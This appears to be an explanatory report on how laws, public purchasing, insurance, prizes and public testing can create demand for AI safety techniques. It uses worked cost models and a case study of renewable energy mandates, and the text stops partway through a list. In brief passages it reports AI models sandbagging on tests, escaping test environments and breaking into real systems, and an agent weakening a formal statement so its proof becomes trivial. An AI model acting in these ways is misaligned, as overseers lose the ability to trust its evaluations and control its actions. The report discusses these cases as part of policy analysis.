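# Regulation and public procurement as sources of demand for AI safety techniques

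## Why a working safety technique may find no buyer

An AI safety technique is a method, tool or service that makes an AI system less likely to cause harm, or that shows how likely harm is. Examples include filters that stop a chatbot from helping with weapons, tests for dangerous abilities, protections against theft, and outside audits. Companies, universities, charities and governments all fund research on these techniques, but a technique comes into use only when an organisation adopts it, by buying it or building its own version, and keeps running it. Governments can influence that decision through laws and the conditions they set on what they buy. Insurers and public testing bodies also have some influence.

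Very few organisations can adopt a safety technique for the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models. Training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of research on AI risks, and the leading companies keep stronger systems in-house than the ones they sell. A university group with a grant can show that a safeguard works on a small model of its own, but the safeguard won't protect anyone from a frontier model unless one of the few companies that train such models adopts it. If those companies decline, the group has no other customers.

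AI developers may have sound commercial reasons not to buy a safety technique that works. Much of its benefit is an externality, meaning a harm or benefit, such as factory smoke, that falls on people outside a transaction, so neither buyer nor seller has to count it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example of a harmful externality from AI: when a system makes it possible to create sexual images of someone without consent, the victim bears the harm, which does not appear in the developer's accounts. If a safeguard costs a developer $10 million and spares other people $100 million of harm, society gains overall but the developer loses money. Competition makes this worse, since a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to one that does not.

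Another obstacle is that when a firm shares a safety breakthrough it paid to develop, its competitors can use the result for free. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, calls this the appropriability problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly describes AI safety research as having high upfront costs and benefits that spill over to others, and treats public grants as essential for that reason.

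Grants are a form of technology-push policy, which encourages innovation by paying for research and development. Demand-pull policy instead enlarges the market for the results. Arbel proposes both a tax credit for developers' safety research (push) and a tax credit for customers who subscribe to AI services with a safety certificate (pull). Push policy can produce a technique without giving any developer a new reason to use it.

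Rules that create demand are either performance standards or design standards. A performance standard sets a result and leaves the method open, for example by capping the score a model may get on a hacking test. A design standard prescribes the method, such as removing hacking material from the training data. Performance standards let developers look for cheaper or better methods, but they depend on accurate tests, and AI tests are still poor. Models sometimes do worse on a test than they could, which researchers call sandbagging. Design standards are easier for an inspector to check, but they tie everyone to the method that looked best when the rule was written.

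### What the developer gets out of it

Developers need less outside pressure to adopt a safety technique that also benefits them. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They also asked whether each line of research would help the company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. The largest share of papers, 39%, concerned better use of human feedback. Companies have good reason to do this work, because training a model on people's ratings of its answers began as a safety technique but also made chatbots more helpful. Safety by design, such as formal proofs about a system's behaviour, accounted for 3% of the papers, and none covered the dangers of AI systems interacting with one another. Delaney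 and colleagues expected company incentives in both areas to stay weak. Their counts leave out unpublished work and are more than two years old, but asking what a company gains from a technique is still a useful way to classify techniques.

Some safety techniques pay for themselves because customers want reliable answers and developers compete to provide them. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, advertises that the share of false claims on its own stress test fell from 23.4% for its Kimi K3 model to 8.3% for the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyzes how far this kind of demand goes. In his analysis, competing firms, such as travel agencies with booking chatbots, lose money when the chatbot misbehaves, so they spend on safety themselves and pay more for access to a safer model. The company that supplies the underlying model still tends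 to invest too little, because it captures only part of what its safety work is worth to the other firms. The analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks.

Developers have a commercial reason to protect model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the files has the model, so a theft can give a rival an asset worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers therefore spend a good deal on security, though perhaps not enough. They take their own lost sales into account, but have less reason to consider what a criminal or a hostile state might do with the stolen model.

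Developers sometimes adopt safety techniques voluntarily, even at some disadvantage to themselves. A well-documented case is Moonshot's work in October 2026, again with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone can download the files of this open-weight model, and Moonshot cannot recall them or update their safeguards afterwards. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company found that the model had grown steadily better at exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model is rewarded for completing tasks successfully. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

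Moonshot then ran a comparison that developers rarely publish. It tested the released model and a version trained without the removal on a set of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each model had three attempts to make each program run code of the attacker's choosing. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released one on 81%.

That reduction is real but modest. The older Kimi K3 had scored 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, so the filtered model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Filtering can do more when it starts earlier. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested models whose makers had filtered dangerous biological knowledge out of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and found that they withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining meant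 to put the knowledge back. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on top of the finished K3, so its filter could not remove anything K3 had already learned.

The commercial cost to Moonshot is hard to estimate. Security firms use exploit-finding models for defence, and some may now prefer a rival such as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count. Most other buyers would notice little difference. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on a test of ordinary coding work, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Developers may well be most likely to adopt a safety technique voluntarily when, as here, it means giving up a skill that few customers pay for.

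Developers may not adopt a working safety technique if it brings them little benefit. Intrusive outside assessment is the clearest example. Assessors need to see models, training data and internal records, and their findings may delay a launch, while the customer sees no difference in the product. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists worries about confidentiality, the priority of commercial delivery, and unawareness of the risks as reasons firms give assessors too little information. Delaying a model is another example, since the developer's loss is immediate and certain.

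In the autumn of 2026, however, two leading developers delayed new models over safety concerns without a legal order. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it judged that the model fell short on unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and the security of its weights. He called this a substantial concession in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Anthropic has also given outside evaluators, including the nonprofit METR, what it calls "employee-like access" to its models (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest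 frontier model to address security*, 2026).

A weak commercial motive therefore does not rule out adoption, but the circumstances were unusual. Over the summer, models from several companies had escaped their test environments and in some cases broken into real systems. OpenAI announced its delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and Anthropic's came weeks after an election in which AI had been a prominent issue. Some of this restraint may be a response to laws that companies expect. Amodei asks for mandatory testing and says he wants to use "market-like forces" to bring the rest of the industry along, which suggests that some developers do not yet have enough reason to follow.

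### Four ways to create demand, and the case for markets

Four channels could change a developer's choice:

- **Law** can make a technique a condition of doing business, so that refusing it costs more than adopting it.
- **Purchasing** ties revenue to adoption when a government or other large customer will sign contracts only with suppliers that use the technique.
- **Insurance** turns a remote risk into a bill that arrives this year, if the insurer charges more, or refuses cover, where the technique is missing.
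- **Public testing** lets customers, journalists and legislators compare models on safety, which gives a developer a reputation to lose.

Some writers expect the channels that run through contracts and prices to do much of the work. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, name four "market governance" mechanisms: insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence. They start from the observation that companies hesitate to use AI because they cannot judge its risks. To express this they use a standard formula for the risk-adjusted value of an investment:

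RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how widely the return may vary, and λ measures how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a business expects an AI tool to earn $10 million, with a standard deviation of $4 million, and λ is 1. The tool is then worth $6 million to the business. If an audit halves the uncertainty, the value rises to $8 million, and the business should be willing to pay up to $2 million for the audit, or for a tool that comes with one. Buyers would therefore pay for safety evidence without any new law. Tomei and colleagues add that developers with lower risk would attract cheaper capital and win more contracts, which would push competitors to reduce their risk too. This requires developers to disclose risks in a standard form that insurers, purchasers and investors can compare.

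Tomei and colleagues also point to how much money investors manage. Hedge funds, private equity firms, sovereign wealth funds and American pension funds together manage about $33 trillion, and one percent of that is $330 billion. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, gave $46 million to AI safety in 2023. Tomei and colleagues concede that the two sums are not comparable, which greatly weakens their point, because investors want a return and their money would go mostly to techniques that already pay for themselves.

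The main doubt about the argument is that E(X) in the formula is the private return, which, as Tomei and colleagues note, leaves out externalities unless someone adds them. If the tool in the example also carried a chance of serious harm to strangers, its risk-adjusted value to the business would still be $6 million.

In the case studies by Tomei and colleagues, markets responded strongly each time, but to a loss that the payer already carried or that public authority had imposed. Owners of commercial buildings put new roofs on their own property when insurance premiums rose. The video-call company Zoom brought in outside security auditors after its weaknesses became public, and the people at risk were customers who could leave. BP changed course after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which cost it $65 billion in clean-up and legal settlements, and courts and regulators contributed heavily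 to that bill. In the fourth case, the Apollo programme, a government agency wrote the specifications. Tomei and colleagues do not claim that market forces alone can protect society.

Some private demand exists. The trade body techUK reports in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that investors, insurers and purchasing departments in Britain have begun to ask for evidence that AI systems are trustworthy, though techUK has an interest in that market's growth. The UK government has found that customers' poor understanding of AI risks still limits demand.

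### What would count as success

A policy can appear to have caused adoption that would have happened anyway. The adoption it did cause is called additionality, and Moonshot's filter shows how hard that is to isolate. Moonshot said it added the filter because it did not want an open release to extend what hacking models can do. But about a week earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), China had proposed export controls on AI tools that generate malware or find vulnerabilities. American and British public testers had also examined Kimi K3 and concluded, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone directed it and gave it access. Moonshot would have added the same filter whether it acted from conviction, fear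 of regulation or embarrassment. Researchers usually separate such causes by comparing many firms that a policy covers with many that it does not, but frontier AI has only a handful of firms to compare.

To be effective, an adopted technique must also reduce or reveal harm in use. The UK roadmap cites an estimate that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. A rule that pushed companies to buy those tools would increase adoption but could make outcomes worse.

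Voluntary demand for a safety technique may also not last, because a developer can quietly drop a measure it chose to adopt, particularly when a competitor pulls ahead. OpenAI once promised its safety team 20% of the computing power the company had secured, but by Arbel's account the team ended up with 1% to 2%.

A law or contract is most likely to fail all these tests if it asks only for a document. That gives a developer reason to write one, which it can do without changing anything about the model. By early 2026 a dozen developers, including OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver, had published frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities they watch for and what they will do if they find them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these the most detailed form of voluntary risk management in use, but also reports that outsiders had barely checked whether companies follow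 them. Companies had kept an earlier set of voluntary commitments unevenly. Tomei and colleagues fear "safety washing", which they compare to investment funds calling themselves green based on inconsistent metrics.

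## What economic models predict about creating buyers

Simple economic models treat a developer's decision about a safety technique as a comparison of yearly sums. C is what the technique costs the developer, including staff, computing power, licence fees and any profit it loses through delay. B is what the developer itself gains, such as fewer failures in front of customers or a smaller risk of theft. Without outside pressure, a developer that cares only about profit adopts when

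B ≥ C

Harm that the technique spares other people is an externality, so it appears on neither side.

Each of the four channels adds something to the left-hand side. A law adds qF, where F is the penalty for refusing and q is the chance that the regulator detects the refusal and makes the penalty stick. A purchasing condition adds M, the profit on contracts that a refusing developer cannot sign. An insurer adds P, the reduction in the premium. A public test changes B through reputation, by an amount R. The developer now adopts when

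B + R + qF + M + P ≥ C

Suppose the technique costs $20 million a year and brings the developer $5 million, so that using it loses the developer $15 million a year. A single fine of $1 million is too small to change the decision, because even a developer that is certain to get caught saves $14 million by refusing. A fine of $1 million a day can reach $365 million in a year, which makes refusing more expensive on average if the chance of getting caught exceeds about 4%.

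The required q depends on how the law is drafted. If the daily fine starts only when the regulator gives notice, and the developer can comply within 30 days, F is at most $30 million and q has to reach about 50%. The required q also depends on whether the technique delays a release. If it causes a one-week delay, and the developer permanently loses $20 million of profit for each day, C rises to $160 million and q has to be about 42%.

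If the customer checks before signing, a developer that fails a purchasing condition is almost certain to lose the contract, whereas it discounts a fine by the chance of escaping it. But M is the lost profit, which is much smaller than the value of the contract. In the example, losing a $100 million contract with a 15% profit margin costs the developer $15 million, which is just enough to close the gap. M may be close to zero if computing power is scarce and the developer can sell the same capacity to someone else.

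An insurer can afford to cut the premium only by what it expects to save on claims. If the technique lowers the yearly chance of a $500 million insured loss from 2% to 1%, the premium cut, P, is about $5 million. Harm to people who will never win a claim does not affect the premium. The gain from a public test, R, depends on whether customers read the results and whether the test distinguishes between models.

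The channels can close the gap together. With R at $2 million, M at $4 million and P at $5 million, only $4 million remains, and the daily fine is then enough if q is just over 1%. The model also treats developers as simple profit-seekers. The delays that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the autumn of 2026 fit it only if B includes conviction or the hope of influencing future laws.

### Whether anyone invests in supplying the technique

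A law can make developers willing to buy something that nobody has yet invented. Suppose a start-up must spend $100 million on research before it has a product. Five frontier developers would then pay it $10 million a year each, or $50 million in total after running costs, but only while the law lasts. If the law survives each year with probability s, the start-up can expect 50s in the first year, 50s² in the second and so on. In millions of dollars, the sum is

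50s / (1 − s)

This equals the $100 million research cost when s = 2/3. Such a law has only about a 20% chance of lasting four years, so the requirement looks easy to meet. This is because the start-up recovers half its outlay in every year the law survives, and because the example ignores several things that would worry investors. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Yearly survival chance at which the start-up breaks even |
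|---|---|
| No change | 67% |
| Investors require a 20% annual return | 80% |
| The first sale comes two years later | 77% |
| Buyers bargain the price down by half | 80% |
| Three of the five developers build their own version | 83% |
| A grant pays for half the research | 50% |

Some of these problems are likely to occur together. If three developers build their own version and investors also require 20%, the start-up breaks even only if repeal is impossible.

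Having few buyers makes a low price more likely. Once the start-up has spent its $100 million, any price above its running costs is better than no sale, and each buyer knows this. Economists call this the hold-up problem. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) models it for a vaccine maker that must negotiate with a donor after investing. A supplier that expects this negotiation invests too little, or nothing.

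Having few buyers also increases the risk from repeal. A supplier with thousands of customers can easily withstand losing one, but here each developer accounts for a fifth of the revenue, and repeal could remove all five at once. Each developer has a good reason to lobby against the law, because repeal would save it $15 million a year. A start-up that has not yet sold anything has much less to spend on defending the law.

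Copying by developers hurts the supplier but not necessarily safety, since a developer that builds its own version has still adopted the technique. The harm occurs when a start-up expects to be copied and decides against the research. The developers may then have to do the work themselves, and five separate programmes would cost $500 million instead of $100 million.

Whether developers do the research themselves depends on how long they expect the law to last. Spread over ten years, $100 million of research costs a developer $10 million a year, the same as the licence fee it replaces. Spread over three years, it costs $33 million a year, and the daily fine then requires a q of about 10% instead of 4%. A law can therefore lead to a lot of adoption without creating much of a market for outside suppliers, so those suppliers' sales are a poor measure of the law's effect.

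### Paying for results

Governments and charities can also promise money for the result they want. A prize pays whoever first meets a stated goal. An advance market commitment is a binding promise, made before a product exists or is produced at scale, to buy or subsidise it if it meets a stated specification. Donors have used one for vaccines, and companies have made similar promises for carbon removal.

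Promises to pay for results are most useful when the people doing the work know more about their chances than the funder does. Suppose ten teams could each attempt a problem for $2 million, and the funder expects one to succeed but cannot tell which. Grants to all ten would cost $20 million. If the teams cannot tell either, a prize saves nothing, because a team with a 10% chance will risk $2 million only for a prize of at least $20 million. But a team that knows it has a 50% chance, perhaps from unpublished results, will try for a prize of $4 million. A cautious team would want a larger prize in either case.

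Advance market commitments also address the hold-up problem, because the donor fixes the subsidy before the supplier invests. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes the original design, in which donors add to the price of each dose if the maker agrees to charge poor countries close to the cost of production. The maker earns back its research costs and the product stays affordable. A signed contract of this kind would make the AI start-up's income depend less on whether a law survives the next election.

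The right funding design depends on how far away the technology is. For a distant target, the main task is to encourage research, and the funder knows little about which approaches might work. For a product that is nearly ready, the main task is to get enough of it made. A flat subsidy per dose gives a sole supplier little reason to build a large factory, because it can build a small one and still collect the whole fund, only more slowly. Kremer and colleagues recommend paying in proportion to the capacity that a supplier commits to. Capacity matters less for a safety filter, since software costs almost nothing to copy, than for outside audits, which need trained people.

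Politics tends to favour products that are almost ready, because the companies developing them have more reason to lobby than researchers with an early idea, and politicians want successes while they are still in office. Kremer and colleagues also warn that companies will lobby for specifications that suit their own approach and exclude their rivals'. In AI, the developers best able to advise on a safety specification would also be competing for the money.

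A specification is useful only if someone can check whether a product meets it. The supplier faces the hold-up problem again if the funder can refuse payment based on opinion. If the check is easy to fool, the funder may pay for a product that passes without meeting the specification. Economists call this second problem Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

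Suppose that making a model safer costs $30 million, making it merely look safer on the test costs $3 million, and the prize is $40 million. Honest work earns a profit of $10 million, and cheating earns more on average unless the judges catch at least 68% of cheats. With a $100 million prize, the judges need to catch only 27%, because a cheat who is caught loses more. These figures assume that honest work always succeeds. If it succeeds only half the time, the judges have to catch 77% of cheats even with the $100 million prize. The temptation to game a test is therefore greatest on hard research problems, which is also where AI safety tests are weakest.

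### Proposals for milestone payments and prizes

The most detailed plan of this kind for AI comes from ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim. In *Safe AI Made in the EU*, Rehse, Valet and Walter (2024) argue that European policy mostly forbids unsafe AI or makes it expensive, while its innovation funds support AI in general. They propose that the EU define a series of safety milestones and pay a fixed sum to the first developer to reach each one. Harder milestones would earn larger payments, and developers that missed one milestone could compete for the next. Firms and universities could enter, and the EU could require entrants to be based in Europe or to publish their models.

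The plan borrows from how developers raised money for ever larger models, which investors paid for because performance had improved predictably with data and model size. Rehse and colleagues hope that milestones would lead developers to a similarly predictable path for safety. They suggest factual accuracy as one possible measure.

They worry that developers could game a safety test. A test that looked for forbidden words, for instance, would produce models that avoid the words and cause harm in other ways. They propose red teaming, in which several independent groups try to provoke bad behaviour and judge the results. They would also measure general quality through blind public comparisons of chatbots, because a model that never produced anything would score best on safety alone. These comparisons would guard against useless models, but voters may still prefer a pleasant answer that is wrong.

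To set the payments, the EU would ask a random sample of registered developers for the smallest reward that would persuade them to compete. Developers have a reason to exaggerate this figure, so the survey also asks what each would pay for AI chips. Each developer then receives an offer of chips at the price named by another developer whose minimum reward was similar. A developer that exaggerates will probably be matched with one whose plans really are expensive, and the chips will be offered at an unattractive price.

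Rehse and colleagues concede that participants might misunderstand the scheme or collude. Both problems look serious at the frontier. If there are only five developers, one may have no similar respondent to be matched with, and five companies can coordinate more easily than fifty. The scheme would probably work better for milestones that universities and smaller firms could also reach.

Interest in prizes has grown in 2026, as people made rich by AI companies look for ways to spend large sums on safety. Delaney, in *AI safety prizes*, argues that prizes suit these donors because checking a result takes less expert time than judging many applications, and AI may soon help with the checking. Independent judges could also make it easier for researchers to accept money from employees of AI companies. He also lists the usual drawbacks: competing teams keep useful results to themselves and repeat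 one another's work, and some cannot afford to work unpaid for a prize they may not win. Smaller prizes for partial results that winners must share would help with both problems, as would combining prizes with grants.

Delaney also argues that a donor with high investment returns should keep the money invested and pay later, which could more than double its value. But a reader's reply to the essay points out that if researchers could earn the same returns, they would value a £2 million prize in a year's time no more than £1 million today. The donor therefore gains only if it expects better returns than the researchers do.

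The case for prizes is much stronger in some parts of AI safety than in others. Delaney is most hopeful about hardware that verifies what a data centre is doing, such as a device that lets the centre run existing models but not train new ones. Engineers can specify what such a device must do and what it may cost, and a donor could promise to buy a set number. Tests of AI control, in which a weaker model has to spot sabotage by a stronger one, are somewhat harder to specify.

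Some puzzles in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, are suitable for prizes. For example, the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for finding a hidden trigger in a model. But Delaney doubts that anyone can define exactly what would count as solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. A panel of researchers could decide, but contestants would have reason to please the panel.

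A prize for an invention also does little to get developers to use it. In the worked example, a $100 million prize would pay for the research, but each developer would still lose money on the technique every year. An advance market commitment could cover those losses, at a cost of $75 million a year for all five developers. A law could get developers to use the technique at little public expense if detection were good enough. With the prize as well, the start-up would not have to worry about the law being repealed, so prizes and laws work better together than either does alone.

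### When the technique gets cheaper

A fall in C can create as many buyers as a fine. The clearest recent example is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program behaves according to a precise specification. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI could safely write these proofs because a small, well-tested program can check them and reject any that are invalid. He expected this to change the economics of formal verification. AI developers could most naturally use it for the software that guards model weights or confines a model during tests. Proving things about the behaviour of a large model itself is much harder.

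The traditional benchmark is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). Its proof took 20 person-years for about 10,000 lines of code, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, estimates the total at about 25 person-years, including design and programming, and thinks repeating the work would take fewer than 10.

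Verifying larger programs looked hopeless. The limited data suggest that effort grows with the square of a program's length, so 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years. At that rate, verifying the 40 million lines of Linux would take more than 100 million person-years, even if the estimate starts from the smaller effort of repeating seL4.

In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the work as evidence that verification no longer needs years of expert effort. The team started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned 239 of these tests into proofs that the program will not crash on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic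 Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

Comparing the 20 person-years spent on the seL4 proof with the few weeks spent on the library proofs doesn't show how much less work proofs now take, because the two prove different things. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires, while the library proofs rule out crashes and memory errors under stated conditions. The library proofs also assume a RISC-V processor, and most servers use x86 chips. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) describes what he believes is the first published proof covering a complete Linux program on an x86 chip.

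*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes an MIT project that is a fairer comparison with seL4. The two researchers used AI agents to verify xv6, a teaching kernel of 6,657 lines, and found 11 bugs in it. This took 102 days, including building their tools, which is at most about one person-year of work even if both did nothing else. Unlike the original seL4 proof, theirs covers several processor cores running at once, but it does not show that programs always make progress or that one program cannot leak data to another. Both researchers are leading experts and planned the proof in detail, so an ordinary company might need longer.

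These results suggest that the labour cost of proof has fallen at least tenfold and perhaps twentyfold. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* had forecast a 3- to 10-fold speed-up over several years. Theorem's *lf-lean* reports a 350-fold saving on an easier task, in which AI translated a textbook's 1,276 formal statements from one proof language to another.

Adopting verified code takes more than proving it correct, however. Developers also have to fit it into their products, accept any loss of speed and update the proofs whenever the code changes. Earlier verified software often had few users. One team spent ten years on miTLS, a verified program for secure internet connections, but most organisations kept using the unverified OpenSSL.

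The split between these costs determines how much legal pressure adoption still requires. If $16 million of the $20 million in the worked example pays for proof, a twentyfold fall in the cost of proof reduces C to $4.8 million, which is less than B, so the developer adopts without any law. If proof accounts for only half, C falls to $10.5 million, and the daily fine still leads to adoption only if q is at least about 1.5%.

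A regulator could instead keep the pressure constant and require proofs for longer programs. If proofs took a twentieth of the effort, a rule could cover programs only about four and a half times as long, because effort grows with the square of the code's length.

When proofs are easy to produce, a badly written rule is also easier to satisfy. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) warns that an AI agent rewarded for completing a proof has reason to weaken the claim it is proving. In one example, a model had to formalise the false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. It restricted x to whole numbers, and because no whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, the statement became trivially provable. The paper also cites tests in which leading models wrote specifications that had almost perfect grammar but matched the real code only about 46% of the time.

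A law that required only "formally verified" software would therefore encourage empty proofs. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to replace that phrase with the properties they have proved and the assumptions they rely on. A regulator could be just as specific, for example by requiring proof that no outside input can make the weight-storage software expose its memory. Somebody independent would still have to check that the formal statement matches what the regulator intended.

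### Inputs that nobody has measured

The dollar figures in the worked examples are illustrative because nobody has published reliable values for most of the inputs. Developers know roughly what a safeguard costs in staff and computing power but rarely disclose it. Moonshot, for example, gave no cost figure for its hacking filter. Even developers can only guess at the sales they lose through delay. Nobody has measured how much profit a frontier developer loses by refusing a purchasing condition, how much a good test result adds to its sales, or how often developers copy an outside supplier's technique.

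The survival chance s is easier to estimate, since researchers can look at how long comparable rules have lasted, though AI politics may be less stable than most. The chance of detection, q, will stay uncertain the longest. If five developers all refused and q were 4%, a regulator would impose about two penalties in ten years, far too few to show whether q was 4% or 2%. At 4%, the daily fine in the example is just about enough to make developers comply, while at 2% every developer would do better to refuse.

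## What patent and cost data show about energy and pollution mandates

Energy and pollution mandates are old enough, and cover enough companies, for researchers to measure effects that nobody has yet measured for AI. Iowa required its utilities to buy renewable power more than thirty years ago, and most American states have since passed similar rules. The federal government has limited sulphur dioxide from new power stations since 1971. Both policies created demand for equipment that would otherwise have sold poorly, and economists have studied their effects on installations, prices and patents.

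### How a renewable portfolio standard works

A renewable portfolio standard requires electricity sellers to obtain a set share of their power from renewable sources. A regional registry issues one certificate for every megawatt-hour (MWh) that a wind farm or other qualifying plant generates. One MWh is roughly what an American home uses in a month. The plant's owner can sell the certificate with the electricity or separately. Each year, electricity sellers hand in certificates to prove they have met their share. A company that sells 10 million MWh in a year under a 20% rule needs 2 million certificates.

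Many states let a seller make an alternative compliance payment, a fixed sum for each certificate it lacks. At $50 per certificate, the payment caps this company's cost at $100 million, because nobody would pay more than $50 for a certificate. But if the payment is too low, the rule will not lead to new construction. Suppose a new wind farm needs $70 per MWh to break even and can sell its electricity for $40. It needs another $30 from certificates. With a $50 payment, the certificate price can rise to $30 and the farm goes ahead. With a $20 payment, sellers would pay the state rather than buy certificates at $30, and the farm would not be built. Barbose (2026), in *U.S. State Electricity Resource Standards*, attributes large shortfalls in Delaware and Maryland to payments lower than those of other states in the region.

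In the previous section's model, the compliance payment is the penalty F. The chance of detection, q, is close to 1 because the state only has to count certificates.

These laws have also lasted. Barbose counts standards in 27 states and the District of Columbia, most of them more than ten years old. Between January 2025 and March 2026, state legislators introduced 187 bills on these and similar clean electricity standards, and 16 passed. Only Arizona repealed its renewable standard. One repeal among 29 programmes in 15 months suggests that a programme has about a 97% chance of surviving each year, compared with the 67% that the AI start-up in the earlier example needed to break even.

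However, a law can create less demand than investors expected even if it isn't repealed. No state in the mid-Atlantic region repealed its law, but New Jersey froze its main 2026 target at the 2025 level. Partly because of the freeze, certificate prices across the region fell by about $10 during 2025, to around $25. A wind farm that had counted on $35 lost more than a quarter of its certificate income.

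### Effects on deployment and prices

Annual renewable generation other than hydropower grew by 836 million MWh between 2000 and 2025, and Barbose calculates that state standards required 40% of that growth. Plants that serve or could serve the standards make up 44% of the renewable capacity added since 2000, but only 34% of the capacity added in 2025. These figures don't measure how much of the growth the standards caused. The U.S. Energy Information Administration points out that renewable generation also grew in states without a standard. Texas met its final target in 2008, seven years early, and companies there kept building wind farms.

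Growth beyond the target is hard to interpret. Wind power may already have been so cheap that the rule changed nothing. But companies may also have built early because they expected stricter targets, or built to sell certificates to other states, as Feldman and Levinson (2023) explain in *Renewable Portfolio Standards*. In the last two cases, a standard caused growth that a simple comparison would miss. After allowing for trade between states, they still found only small effects on wind and solar power, and only in some versions of their analysis.

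*Causal Effects of Renewable Portfolio Standards on Renewable Investments and Generation* (Deschenes, Malloy and McDonald, 2023) found a larger effect for wind. It used state data from 1990 to 2019 and a method that allows a standard's effect to vary between states and over time. On average, a standard added between 600 and 1,200 megawatts of wind capacity, an increase of 44%, but had no significant effect on solar. Most of the new wind capacity arrived more than five years after a state adopted its standard. Some earlier studies used data that ended in 2015, just before the average state's requirement doubled, which may be why they found so little effect.

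The estimate for wind is probably the best available, but states with strong winds and sympathetic voters are more likely to adopt a standard, and no statistical method fully removes that bias. The delay matters for judging AI laws, because an evaluation of renewable standards two or three years after they passed would have found almost no effect.

The weak result for solar fits patent data from 25 countries for 1978 to 2003. Broad policies such as tradable certificates mainly encouraged inventions in technologies that could almost compete with fossil fuels. Solar power was much more expensive then, and its inventors responded to targeted subsidies such as feed-in tariffs, which guarantee a price for each unit of electricity. Under a broad rule, a seller buys whichever certificates are cheapest. Some American states therefore reserve part of the target for solar, and Barbose finds the highest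 compliance costs in states where these solar certificates are expensive. A broad AI safety requirement would probably also favour techniques that developers can already apply cheaply, so less mature techniques would need a separate category.

Researchers disagree about what the standards cost. Barbose estimates that compliance costs average about 5% of retail electricity bills, ranging from under 1% in seven states to over 10% in four. Greenstone and Nath compared states that adopted standards with states that did not, and found that average retail prices were 11% higher after seven years and 17% higher after twelve. Over the same periods, the required share of renewable power rose by only 1.8 and 4.2 percentage points. A later version of their work, *Do Renewable Portfolio Standards Deliver Cost-Effective Carbon Abatement?*, keeps the 11% figure and estimates that each ton of carbon dioxide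 avoided cost $86 to $211. It also finds signs that the standards became cheaper after 2010.

The two sets of figures measure different things. Barbose mainly adds up what sellers spend on certificates, compliance payments and contracts, which leaves out some costs to the wider grid. Greenstone and Nath look at the whole retail price, which should include those costs but may also include price rises that had other causes. Many states passed standards as part of sweeping reforms of their electricity markets, and Greenstone and Nath could not separate out the effects of those reforms, according to Axios' *Renewable portfolio standards have delivered cheaper renewable energy* (2019). The true cost is probably somewhere between the two estimates. Even if it is near the lower one, the standards are not the cheapest way to cut emissions. Modelling of the American grid suggests that they typically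 cost about twice as much as the cheapest mix of power sources with the same effect on carbon dioxide.

### Wind power in California

Certificates and capacity figures show whether companies installed more equipment, but not whether anyone invented a better design. *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change* (Nemet, 2009) examined both effects in California, where state and federal policies created a large market for wind turbines in the 1980s. A federal law required utilities to buy power from independent producers, and generous tax credits paid part of the cost of a wind farm.

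Nemet tested three hypotheses on data from 1975 to 2001:

- Demand policies made wind power more profitable and so spread the technology. He compared the cost of wind power with the price utilities paid for it, and tracked installed capacity and investment.
- Operators learned from running the turbines. He measured this by the capacity factor, the electricity a turbine produces as a share of what it would produce at full power all year.
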